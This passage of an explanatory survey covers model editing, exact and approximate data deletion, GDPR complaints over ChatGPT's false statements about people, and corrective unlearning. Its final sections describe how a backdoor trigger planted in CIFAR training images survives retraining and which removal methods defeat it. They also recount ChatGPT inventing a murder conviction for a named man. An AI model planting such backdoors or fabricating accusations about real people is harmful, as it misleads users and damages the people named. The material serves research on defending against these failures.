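The failures were often new errors. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that a 2023 Llama model got wrong after ROME edits. The model still gave the old answer in 20.5 per cent of cases and answered with something like "unknown" in 45 per cent. In the rest, it named the wrong thing or generated unrelated text.

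Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, leaving the parameters alone and putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On the same Llama model, this beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. A model can evidently infer many consequences of a new fact when the prompt contains both the fact and the question, but someone then has to store the fact and supply it whenever it is relevant.

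In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) suggests why edits to the parameters lag behind. In Shi's example, a model learns through fine-tuning that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. It can name her country, but when asked for that country's head of state, it names the leader of her old one. Shi tested Qwen2.5-7B on 213 such questions, in which the edited fact is only a step towards the answer, and had it answer without writing out the steps. It got 30 per cent right after fine-tuning, compared with 54 per cent on the matching questions about its original facts before any edits.

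To answer directly, the network has to represent "her country" as Japan in its middle layers, early enough for later layers to retrieve the head of state. Fine-tuning mostly taught the network to output the word "Japan" at the end. Shi checked this by replacing the internal state at the words for "her country" with the unedited model's state when reading about the new country. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised accuracy from 21–28 per cent, depending on the editing method, to about 55 per cent.

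Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the network to produce that state itself. Its loss is:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the usual loss on the new fact and its paraphrases. L_read measures the distance between the internal state for a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" and the state for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. L_keep measures how far the same edit moves the states for three other people, and w sets the weight of both terms. With this loss, the model answered 71 per cent of the 213 questions correctly.

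LEGIBLE also kept 66 per cent of the model's correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, such as other people's citizenship, compared with 42 per cent for plain fine-tuning. Across the three models in the main experiments, AlphaEdit kept at least 93 per cent of these answers but got only 46 to 53 per cent of the chained questions right. None of the methods both applied the edit to its consequences and preserved the neighbouring facts.

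In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as one of reasoning. They write a short story around each new fact and have the model generate questions that require combining the fact with older knowledge. One copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its prompt, and they train a second copy to produce the same answers, mostly without seeing the story.

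On realistic updates, such as a new chief executive, Qwen3-32B then answered 94 per cent of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 4 per cent after AlphaEdit and 87 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The gap with fine-tuning was wider for questions that needed two or three new facts. When the model reasoned step by step, it got 99 per cent of these right with Gao and colleagues' method and 38 per cent with fine-tuning. Step-by-step reasoning could undo an edit. AlphaEdit's success rate on the edited questions themselves fell from 97 to 18 per cent when the model reasoned before it answered.

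Shi disputes that the models' problem is a lack of reasoning. In Shi's experiments, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' training raised the score on the chained questions only from 30 to 34 per cent. The type of question may explain part of the disagreement. The edited answer is the final answer to "Who leads the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" but only an intermediate step in answering "Who is that leader's spouse?" Shi found that 241 of 300 cases in a standard test were of the first type, on which plain fine-tuning already did well. A high average can therefore hide failure on the second type.

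### Exceptions and rational belief

Gao and colleagues also noticed that their edited models occasionally applied new knowledge where it did not belong. This is a particular danger when the corrected fact is an exception to a rule. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) uses rules extracted from data, such as that spouses typically share citizenship, to test the consequences of edits.

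Suppose a developer edits a model to change a married woman's citizenship from British to Canadian. If she and her husband emigrated and were naturalised together, his citizenship probably needs to change too. If she was Canadian all along and the model was wrong about her, her husband may well be British, and a rule that changes his citizenship to match hers would turn a right answer into a wrong one. The request is the same in both cases, and paraphrases do not help to tell them apart.

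The developer could specify that the husband's citizenship must stay the same. LEGIBLE's L_keep term protects a few chosen subjects in this way. But a list protects only the exceptions somebody thought to include, and a large model contains far too many facts for anyone to check.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that better lists cannot fully solve this. They say that if an edited model's knowledge is supposed to stay consistent, editing is a form of belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. In the classical theory that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, an agent whose new information contradicts its old beliefs should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory and informational value. Despite decades of work by philosophers,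 nobody has found a generally accepted standard for choosing those beliefs, so the problem remains unsolved for model editing too.

Even a clear statement can leave several possibilities open. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some other country. The right conclusion may also depend on the model's other beliefs, so two models could rationally respond differently to the same edit. And a request such as "The Space Needle is in London" lacks the source or supporting evidence a person would normally use to decide how seriously to take it.

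Even if language models have no beliefs to revise, a possibility Hase and colleagues take seriously, their developers still have to decide how far a correction should reach. A model may imitate the many people who wrote its training text without holding a view of its own, or it may be more like a database. But a database can also contain contradictory entries, and the people who maintain it have to decide which to change.

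To measure how far an edit falls short, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the ideal response. They took people, places and relations from Wikidata and specified how some facts depend on others, so that where people studied affects their likely occupation. From this they generated a text of 204 million tokens and trained a small language model on it. They also fitted a Bayesian model, which calculates exact probabilities from the same evidence. For an occupation, the calculation is:

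p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) · p(school)

The sum runs over all the schools that the person might have attended. Suppose that, given the evidence, someone attended an architecture school with probability 0.95 and a law school with probability 0.05. If 80 per cent of the architecture school's graduates are architects and none of the law school's are, the probability that this person is an architect is 0.76. An edit that swaps the probabilities of the two schools should lower it to 0.04. A lawyer who trained as an architect is possible in this scheme, but unlikely.

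Hase and colleagues tested 5,000 edits made with a form of fine-tuning that slightly changes certain weight matrices. The model gave the new answer to the edited question every time. But among edits that should also have changed a related answer, such as the person's occupation, the share of ideal answers to the related question fell from 97 per cent before editing to 1 per cent after. A model that did not update related answers at all would have done about as badly. Answers about other people hardly changed, so these edits would have scored very well on the usual tests of reliability and locality.

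Hase and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limits. They tested one editing method on a model with only 83 million parameters, and a larger model might do better. They also decided which facts depend on which, and nobody has a complete list of these dependencies or an agreed set of probabilities for the real world.

### One misread image, many misread images

With an image, the correct label usually reveals even less about how far the correction should reach, because the same visible error can have different causes. *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports four kinds of mistake in a classifier whose last layer adds up the evidence from concepts people can understand, such as "a hat" or "a green color". The label could be wrong or ambiguous, or the model could lack a concept it needed, detect a concept that was not in the image, or give a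 concept the wrong weight.

How far a correction should reach depends on what caused the error. If the label is wrong, the model's output should not change. One classifier mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because it had wrongly detected "a hat". Setting that detection to zero corrected the prediction for that image without affecting any others. A wrong weight affects every image in which the concept appears. When the classifier mistook a grasshopper for a cricket, Oikarinen and colleagues increased the weight of "a green color" for grasshoppers and reduced it for crickets.

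Five edits of this last kind, which changed ten weights in total, corrected 38 wrong predictions on ImageNet's validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues had picked these edits because they were beneficial, so a typical manual edit would probably do worse.

A developer who knows what caused an error can specify that cause in the correction. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues wanted an image classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photograph of a police van and made a copy with snow covering the road. They then changed one layer so that the snowy road's internal representation produced the same result as the ordinary road's. The update has almost the same form as ROME's, with the snowy road as the key and the ordinary road as the value.

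Rewriting the model with this single pair of images reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, but fine-tuning on the same example did not. The comparison is not quite equal because the two methods used different information. Fine-tuning used the label "police van", which does not indicate that snow was the problem. Rewriting used no label, but its two images differed only in the road.

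Santurkar and colleagues ran a similar test on CLIP, which would classify household objects as iPods if they had a piece of paper with the word "iPod" stuck on them. One edit that made the network treat the written word as a blank area corrected all of these errors in their test. Fine-tuning could also correct many of them, but it tended to have side effects. For example, the model might start to associate the word "iPod" with the object in the training image, or get worse at recognising real iPods.

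Rewriting a rule creates its own problem with exceptions, since snow is a useful clue for some classes, such as skis. The snow edit did little damage here, causing a net increase of three errors on the 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow. But Santurkar and colleagues caution that the same edit would be inappropriate for a classifier with classes that depend on snow. The method applies whatever rule the user chooses, so the user has to judge whether the rule is a good one.

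Often nobody knows what caused an error. For such cases, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, present COAR-EDIT, which looks for parts of the network that contribute to the error. They applied it to an ImageNet classifier with 22,720 filters, small units that each respond to some pattern in the image. For each image, they switched off a random 5 per cent of the filters, recorded the margin, and repeated this 100,000 times. The margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the classifier is right.

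They then fitted a linear model that predicts the margin from the filters left on:

margin ≈ b + Σ wᵢ

The sum covers only the filters that are on, and b is a constant. A filter with a negative weight wᵢ lowers the margin, so switching it off should raise the margin. COAR-EDIT compares each filter's weight for the misread image with its weights for a random sample of other images, and switches off the filters that lower the misread image's margin most relative to that sample.

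In one case the classifier had labelled a ballpoint pen as a keyboard. Switching off three filters corrected the error and left the average margin on other images unchanged, although individual margins rose or fell. Many of the images whose margins changed most, for better or worse, shared features with the original photograph, such as pen-like objects, while those whose margins changed least looked nothing like it. The correction had reached related images, as one might hope, but it made the classifier less accurate or less confident on some of them.

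Shah and colleagues could correct every misclassified image in ImageNet's validation set, one at a time, by switching off filters. The median edit reduced overall accuracy by up to 0.2 per cent, which on 50,000 validation images could mean a net loss of about 100 correct answers to fix one image. They present this method, COAR-EDIT, mainly as a test of their analysis, and expect that it is not the most effective way to edit a model.

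## Deleting a training record

Anyone who edits a model has to decide how far the correction should reach. With data deletion, this is already determined, because the goal is to match the model that the same training program would have produced without the record. If that model would answer ten other questions differently, those answers should change too, even if they get worse. The person requesting a deletion doesn't need to know the right answer, but someone has to find the record.

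### The definition

Let D be the training data, S the forget set and D \ S the retain set, which is everything in D except S. The training algorithm A turns data into a model, so A(D) is the model before deletion. A deletion algorithm U takes this model, the forget set and the data, and returns an updated model. Deletion is exact if:

U(A(D), S, D) has the same distribution as A(D \ S)

The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. The starting parameters and the order of the records vary from run to run, so two retrainings on the same records produce different models. Exact deletion therefore means that every possible model is as likely to result from deletion as from retraining. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) states this condition for one record at a time.

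Retraining from scratch meets the condition, but because of its cost many researchers accept an approximation. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues give, a deletion algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models:

Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] + δ

R can stand for any property of a model, such as labelling a certain photograph "chair". ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small additional allowance. The first inequality requires that deletion at least sometimes produce any kind of model that retraining often produces. The second prevents deletion from often producing kinds of model that retraining almost never would, for instance because they retain a trace of the record.

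Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.001, and 20 per cent of retrained models label the photograph "chair". Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, between 18.0 and 22.2 per cent of models after deletion must do the same. If ε and δ are both zero, the two percentages must be equal and deletion is exact. If ε is 5, one probability can be 148 times the other, so the guarantee is very weak.

The condition applies to the model's parameters, so a filter that only hides an answer does not satisfy it. A tester cannot verify the condition from a single updated model. They would have to run both deletion and retraining many times and compare the results, so many evaluations instead use a membership inference attack, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data.

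### Training in shards

The best-known way to reduce the computation needed for exact deletion is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021.

Suppose a developer has a million labelled photographs. They divide these at random into 20 shards of 50,000 and train a separate model only on each shard. They add each shard's photographs in ten slices of 5,000 and save a copy of the model's parameters before each new slice. To classify an image, they run all 20 models and take the most common label.

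When someone withdraws a photograph, the developer looks up its shard and slice, loads the copy of that shard's model saved just before training on the slice, removes the photograph and repeats the training from there. The other 19 models were never trained on the photograph and can stay as they are. At worst, the work is about a twentieth of full retraining. If the photograph was in the tenth slice, the developer repeats only the last stage of training for one model.

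This deletion is exact only in comparison with retraining the same kind of sharded system, a set of 20 voting models. That system may well be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data, since each of the 20 learns from only 50,000 photographs. Accuracy suffers most on rare classes, because 20 pictures of an unusual breed of cat would average one per shard. Sharding also saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate, because 20 requests for random photographs will affect about 13 of the 20 shards. And the developer has to set up the shards before training, so SISA can't help with a model already trained as one large network.

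Sharding also limits the harm a bad record can do. A cat labelled "chair" can affect only one of the 20 models, and the others will probably outvote it.

### Estimating the retrained model

For a model trained in the ordinary way, a developer can try to calculate the parameters that retraining without the record would have produced. Let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on record z, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the sum of the losses on all records. At θ̂, the gradients of these losses add up to zero. If we remove z, the remaining gradients add up to −∇ℓ(z, θ̂), so θ̂ is no longer quite the minimum.

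Newton's method estimates the new minimum from this gradient and the curvature of the loss:

θ_new = θ̂ + H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the summed loss on the remaining records. It measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. An ordinary training step on z moves the parameters along −∇ℓ, whereas this step has a plus sign and uses H to determine its size and direction.

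The simplest example is a model with one parameter that estimates the average of some numbers. The loss on each number z is ½(θ − z)², and the records are 2, 4 and 9, so θ̂ is 5. To delete the 9, we need its gradient, 5 − 9 = −4, and the curvature of the remaining loss, which is 2 because each of the two remaining records contributes 1. The step gives 5 − 4/2 = 3, exactly the average of 2 and 4.

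The influence function, a closely related method, uses the Hessian for all the records, including the one to delete, so a developer can compute the Hessian once and reuse it to estimate the effect of deleting any record. In the example, this method gives 5 − 4/3, or about 3.67, which is too high. With a thousand records instead of three, the error would be negligible.

The Newton step relies on three assumptions. Training must have reached a minimum, or the gradients don't cancel. The loss must curve upwards in every direction, or H may have no inverse and there may be several minima. The curvature must also stay roughly constant between the old minimum and the new one, which is more plausible if the record had little effect. All three assumptions hold exactly for the average and are reasonable for some linear models with suitable penalties on large parameters.

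Neural networks usually violate the first two. Developers stop training before the gradients cancel, and the loss has many minima and some nearly flat directions. Even for a network with a million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, the matrix H has a trillion entries, so people use approximations.

Even for linear models, the step can leave a small error that may reveal something about the deleted record. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2019 that adding a large enough random term to the training loss masks this error and gives an (ε, δ) guarantee. The errors add up over successive deletions, so the developer eventually has to retrain.

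### When deletion changes an answer

Whether a perfect deletion changes any answers depends on the record's influence. For record i, the memorisation score, which Vitaly Feldman defined in 2020, is:

mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on D] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on D without i]

Here xᵢ is the input, yᵢ its label in the data and f the trained model. The cross-influence of record i on another example j is:

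xinf(i, j) = Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, trained on D] − Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, trained on D without i]

The table applies both scores to invented numbers for three photographs. Each pair gives the probability with the record in the training data, then without it.

| Record to delete | Probability of its own label | Memorisation | Probability of the right label for a similar new photograph | Cross-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
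| One of thousands of tabby cats | 0.99, 0.99 | 0 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0 |
| A cat labelled "chair" | 0.95, 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0 |
| The only photograph of a sphynx, a hairless cat | 0.96, 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.70, 0.25 | 0.45 |

These rows correspond to the three outcomes that Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish. Deleting the tabby's photograph changes nothing, because the network can learn about tabbies from all the other photographs of them. Deleting the mislabelled cat's photograph changes the output for that photograph alone. If the sphynx's owner withdraws its picture, the network will probably misclassify both that picture and other people's sphynxes.

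Triantafillou and colleagues describe the third outcome as harm to other predictions. This fits a record with a correct label, but a bad record can have negative cross-influence. If the cat labelled "chair" had lowered the probability of the right label for another cat from 0.97 to 0.90, its cross-influence would be −0.07, and deleting it would improve the model.

Perfect deletion can remove a right answer, as with the sphynx, or leave a wrong one in place. Suppose a developer fine-tuned a model on 50 quiz questions that still gave Malabo as the capital of Equatorial Guinea. Deleting one of them would probably change nothing, because the other 49 give the same answer. Each question would have a memorisation score near zero, even though together they caused the error. Deleting all 50 might not help either, since the model has also learnt from years of text written when Malabo was the capital.

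Some models need no change when a record has to be deleted. Differential privacy is a property of training algorithms which ensures that adding or removing any one record barely changes the distribution of the resulting models. Its definition uses the same two inequalities as the deletion condition, so a model trained this way already satisfies that condition for any single record. The guarantee weakens for larger forget sets. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1 for one record, ε is 2 for 20 records, and probabilities can then differ by a factor of about 7.4. Meeting the deletion condition doesn't make the model's answers true, so someone could ask for a page about them to be deleted, receive an unchanged model with a valid proof, and still get the same false answer.

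### A crime that no record describes

Some false answers don't come from a false record in the training data. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The crimes and conviction were invented, but the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons, according to the *Complaint* (2025) that noyb, a data protection group based in Vienna, filed on his behalf.

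The training data may have contained a few true details about Holmen and many reports of real murders, and the model probably combined them. If so, there is no false statement to put in the forget set. Any single crime report will have had almost no influence on the answer, and deleting all of them would remove much accurate information. Deleting the pages about Holmen's family might remove the true details, but the retrained model could still invent a story about him. Kalai and colleagues found that models make more errors about facts that rarely appear in their training data, so the deletion might even make an invented story more likely.

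The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has separate articles for correcting data and for erasing them. Article 16, the right to rectification, lets people demand that an organisation correct errors in their personal data or fill in gaps. Article 17, the right to erasure, lets them demand that it delete their data on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

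Rectification resembles model editing, since it requires a correct value to replace a false one. Erasing a training record resembles data deletion and can apply to accurate data. Holmen's case fits neither very well, because there is no training record to erase and the best replacement for the invented story may be a statement that the model has no information about him.

It is also debatable whether an invented answer is personal data. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen, 2026) argues that this depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. The answer about Holmen seems to qualify, since it gave his full name and read like a news summary.

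noyb had filed an earlier complaint in April 2024, with the Austrian data protection authority, for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date because it could not correct the data. It said that it could block data on certain prompts, such as his name, but only by blocking all information about him. noyb asked the authority to investigate the accuracy of OpenAI's processing, bring it into line with the law, make the company answer Schrems's request for access to his data, and impose a fine.

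On Holmen's behalf, noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about him. noyb also asked for a temporary restriction on processing his data and suggested a fine. The legal basis was the GDPR's accuracy principle, Article 5(1)(d), which requires organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data. Deleting the output is simple if it means removing a stored conversation. By asking for fine-tuning, noyb requested model editing or behaviour removal without identifying a training record.

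OpenAI replied that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reported that the newer version could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but that noyb maintained the false information was still in the system. Both could be right in a sense, because search results in the prompt can produce a correct answer while the parameters can still produce the old one. But it is hard to say exactly what remains if nobody can point to a false record or a stored false sentence.

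OpenAI explained why records are hard to find when it responded to another complaint, from a person in the Netherlands who wanted a copy of all the personal data used for training. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), the company said its training data was not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, but such a search could not find every passage about someone. Its search for the complainant's email address found no instances. OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The complainant did not respond further, and the commission treated the matter as resolved.

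In May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three other Canadian privacy regulators published *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind early versions of ChatGPT. The Office's accompanying *Backgrounder* reports that OpenAI had developed a way to block specific personal details about a public figure while still providing other information. Schrems had wanted this two years earlier, though as described it would not cover a private person like Holmen. OpenAI was also using web search to handle correction requests and had begun to mask names, phone numbers and other personal information in its training data.

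Blocking and web search change what users see without deleting anything from the model. Filtering future training data doesn't change the current model, but once a new model trained on the filtered data replaces it, the result is close to retraining without the removed records. OpenAI, for example, has retired its early ChatGPT models. But a filter removes only the passages it detects, and it can't remove a falsehood that doesn't appear in any passage.

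Both noyb complaints were still open in late 2026, and neither had produced a ruling on whether OpenAI must change a model's parameters to correct a false statement about a person. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority attempted a settlement in the Schrems case and then decided that the case was not its alone to handle. The Irish commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows it as pending two years and five months after filing. The Irish commission also took the lead in Holmen's case, which the list shows as pending after one year and eight months, with no logged step since June 2025. Meanwhile, the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that the Italian authority had imposed on OpenAI for several GDPR violations, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI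 and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

### How requests affect one another

A record's influence depends on the other records in the data. If two pages contain the same fact about Alice, deleting one may change nothing, but the other may then have a high memorisation score. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of a woman who tries a new chatbot, finds nothing worrying and leaves her data in. A few weeks later, after several other records have been deleted, the updated model repeats her personal information.

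A deletion request is adaptive if it responds to earlier updates. Researchers showed in 2021 that adaptive requests can invalidate SISA's guarantee. The argument that SISA is exact assumes that requests do not depend on how the records were divided into shards. But the published models can reveal something about that division, so people who choose their requests after seeing the models may in effect be choosing by shard.

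Cianfarani and Cohen also separate individual requests from collective ones, in which people coordinate using knowledge of the whole dataset. To see how much coordination can matter, they consider people who want to do as much damage as possible to a model that memorises its training labels and guesses everything else. The inputs fall into two groups, each making up half of what the model will face, and all inputs in a group have the same label. The requesters can delete about half the training data. The model gets worse only if they delete every record of a group. It then guesses for that group, and its overall error rises by 25 percentage points.

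In a large dataset, each group has about an even chance of being small enough to delete completely. People who know the sizes succeed if at least one group is small enough, which has probability 3/4, so they raise the expected error by 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. People who must pick a group blindly succeed half the time, so they raise it by 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Coordination therefore makes the damage 1.5 times as large. In a similar example, adaptivity gave individual requesters an advantage of only about 6 per cent.

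The effects can be larger in practice. Cianfarani and Cohen trained an image classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and then deleted 9,000 of them, 1,000 at a time, retraining after each batch. Accuracy fell from roughly 88 per cent to 83.2 per cent when they chose the photographs at random, and to 81.6 per cent when they started with those estimated to add the most to accuracy. It fell to 62.7 per cent when they recalculated these estimates after every batch.

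Recalculating which records to delete helps requesters a great deal, because nobody can compute the best set of deletions for a real dataset. In theory, requesters who know all the data could work out that set at the start, and would then gain nothing from adapting if the developer retrains each time. The damage was much smaller with SCRUB, an approximate deletion method that trains the updated model to imitate the old one except on the forget set. The experiments cover only one small network and a hostile requester, and a developer could respond by collecting replacement data. Still, many researchers test deletion methods on randomly chosen records, which can underestimate the effect of real requests on a model.

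Deleting one person's record can also expose someone who didn't request deletion, even when the deletion is perfect. Suppose a company publishes the median of five salaries, which are 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 euros. The median is 40,000. The company then deletes the 60,000 salary at that person's request and recomputes the median of the remaining four, taking the lower of the two middle values. It publishes 30,000, which is another person's salary and was supposed to stay private.

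Publishing an exact median is risky anyway, but Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, construct a task that is safe until someone deletes a record. The dataset contains ordinary records and an attacker's markers. The approximate number of markers determines which batch of statistical questions about the ordinary records the algorithm must answer. It can answer any one batch with enough noise to satisfy differential privacy. But each time the attacker deletes enough markers, perfect retraining answers a new batch, and eventually the attacker can combine the answers to reconstruct almost all the ordinary records. The number of markers needed can be tiny compared with the dataset.

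The proof shows that a deletion method can match retraining perfectly and still leak data in this way. It relies on an artificial task and does not show that existing methods do so. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues therefore propose a separate condition for protecting the remaining records. An algorithm is "undeleted-safe" if someone who has only its first output and the values of the deleted records could simulate all its later outputs. Publishing an exact sum meets this condition, because anyone can subtract the deleted value from the old total, but publishing an exact median does not. An algorithm that publishes one result and then ignores every deletion request also meets the condition, so the condition can supplement the definition of data deletion but can't replace it.

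## Removing an effect when only some of its causes are known

Data deletion starts from a list of records to remove. A developer who has found three photographs of cats labelled "chair" seldom has a complete list, and the training data may contain hundreds more. The developer wants the model to stop calling cats chairs, whichever records caused the error. This is called behaviour removal, or unlearning in the broad sense.

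Triantafillou and colleagues define it by a different reference model. Let S_full be all the records in the training data D that show the behaviour, and let the forget set S contain those that somebody has found. A removal algorithm U succeeds if:

U(A(D), S, D) has approximately the same distribution as A(D \ S_full)

The algorithm receives only the examples in S, but it must produce a model that matches one trained without any examples of the behaviour. If S includes every such example, behaviour removal and data deletion are the same problem. Otherwise, they can require very different changes to the model. For example, deleting three photographs may barely change the model's behaviour if many similar ones remain in the training data.

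S does not determine S_full. Suppose all three photographs show tabbies and the same annotator labelled them. S_full could be every cat labelled "chair", only the tabbies labelled "chair", or everything that annotator labelled, and the retrained model would depend on which set was removed. Similarly, an edit request does not fully specify its scope.

For some abilities, no choice of S_full makes sense. Triantafillou and colleagues mention edge detection, which an image classifier could learn from almost any picture. Developers of large language models often don't know which records produced a behaviour, and the examples in their forget set may not come from the training data.

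The wider goal also needs different tests. If a membership inference attack fails to detect that the three photographs were in the training data, that is a good sign for data deletion, but the model could still call all other cats chairs.

### A dispute over names

Triantafillou and colleagues call data deletion "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for removing behaviour. They argue that learning generalises beyond the training records, so its reverse should too.

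In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) take almost the opposite view. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for data deletion, its established meaning, and use words such as "suppression", "editing" or "alignment" for the rest. They argue that most requests to make a language model forget something are about policy. If a model has to forget how to make bombs, somebody must decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. If it has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody must decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. Such questions can't be answered from the training data.

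They also worry that loose use of the word "unlearning" lets researchers claim too much. Suppose a company copies mathematical reasoning from another model without permission, trains its own model on it, and later has to remove the influence of that data. The company's model might refuse every question in the copied set and still be better at mathematics because it was trained on that set. A test that checks only for refusals would count this as success. By the retraining standard, the model should lose any ability that a model retrained without the copied data would lack.

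The two groups agree on most of the substance. Both treat deletion and the wider goal as separate problems, judge deletion against a model retrained without the specified records, and want researchers to say which problem they are solving. Yoon and colleagues would even accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if researchers qualify it consistently and tie each qualifier to a guarantee. Triantafillou and colleagues are less keen on the labels "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because these could describe either what a method starts from or what it achieves.

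They differ more on whether the wider goal has a reference model, which seems to depend on the case. If an attacker has planted 500 poisoned images, S_full is a definite set even if nobody can list it, but "harmful behaviour" has no such set until someone decides what is harmful.

### Corrective unlearning

Poisoned and mislabelled data are therefore good test cases for behaviour removal. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) define the task as removing the harm done by corrupted training data when the developer has identified only part of that data. They assume the identified part is a random sample of the corrupted data, as it would be if staff had carefully checked randomly selected records. They then measure accuracy separately on new inputs of the affected kind, such as images containing an attacker's trigger, and on all other inputs.

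Goel and colleagues give three ways in which removing corrupted data differs from deleting data for privacy. First, removing corrupted records should improve the model, whereas deletion for privacy tends to make it worse because the records people withdraw are usually accurate. Second, retraining without the identified records is no longer the gold standard, because it still uses all the corrupted records that nobody found. Third, nobody needs a guarantee that the bad records have left no trace, as long as the model stops making the mistakes they caused.

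A developer can sometimes use the identified records to find the others. But Goel and colleagues cite results in learning theory which suggest that this may be impossible when the corruption is subtle, the sample is small and each record has many dimensions. In their main experiments with a trigger, for example, the developer has at most 500 identified images, each made up of 3,072 numbers.

The experiments used two kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The first, a planted trigger or backdoor, turned 0.3 per cent of the pixels (about three) white in the bottom right corner of some training images and changed the labels of all these images to the same class. A model trained on this data learns to output that class for images with those white pixels. The second swapped the labels of half the cat images with those of half the dog images in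 CIFAR-10, and did the same with maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. The corrupted images made up 10 per cent of the training data in the cat and dog swap and 1 per cent in the other tests.

Goel and colleagues then varied the share of corrupted images included in the forget set from 10 to 100 per cent and compared five methods. As expected, retraining from scratch did best when all the corrupted images were identified. Its results on the swapped labels improved steadily as the share rose, but it had no effect on the trigger until the share reached 80 per cent. Even then it did not remove the trigger's effect, although only about 100 poisoned images remained among 50,000. Retraining deletes the identified images exactly, so a method can meet the strictest definition of data deletion and still leave an attacker's trigger working.

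Fine-tuning on the remaining data failed on the trigger for the same reason. SCRUB, which trains the model to match its original outputs except on the forget set, did somewhat better on the trigger but worse on the swap. Bad Teacher, which makes the outputs for the forget set random, did poorly on both because a random label is rarely correct.

The exception was Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD). For each parameter, SSD estimates how strongly the loss on the forget set depends on it, compared with the loss on the other data. It then shrinks the parameters for which this ratio exceeds a threshold, and shrinks those with the highest ratios most. SSD removed the trigger's effect with only 10 per cent of the poisoned images identified, but it did not reduce the effect of the swapped labels. After the trigger repairs, accuracy on unaffected images was 8.9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and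 3.3 points lower on CIFAR-100.

The ratios suggest why. For the trigger, a few parameters had extreme ratios, some around 800, so a small part of the network probably linked the white pixels to the attacker's class. For the swap, no ratio reached 200, so the confusion between the two classes seems to have been spread over many parameters that the network also needed for other things.

Goel and colleagues repeated the trigger test on PCam, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue that the model classifies by whether they contain a tumour. SSD again worked when few of the poisoned images had been identified, and retraining again needed most of them. This time SCRUB also did well. PCam has only two classes, so a model that moves away from the wrong label can only move to the right one. With ten classes, eight of the nine other labels would also be wrong.

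### Patterns and accidents

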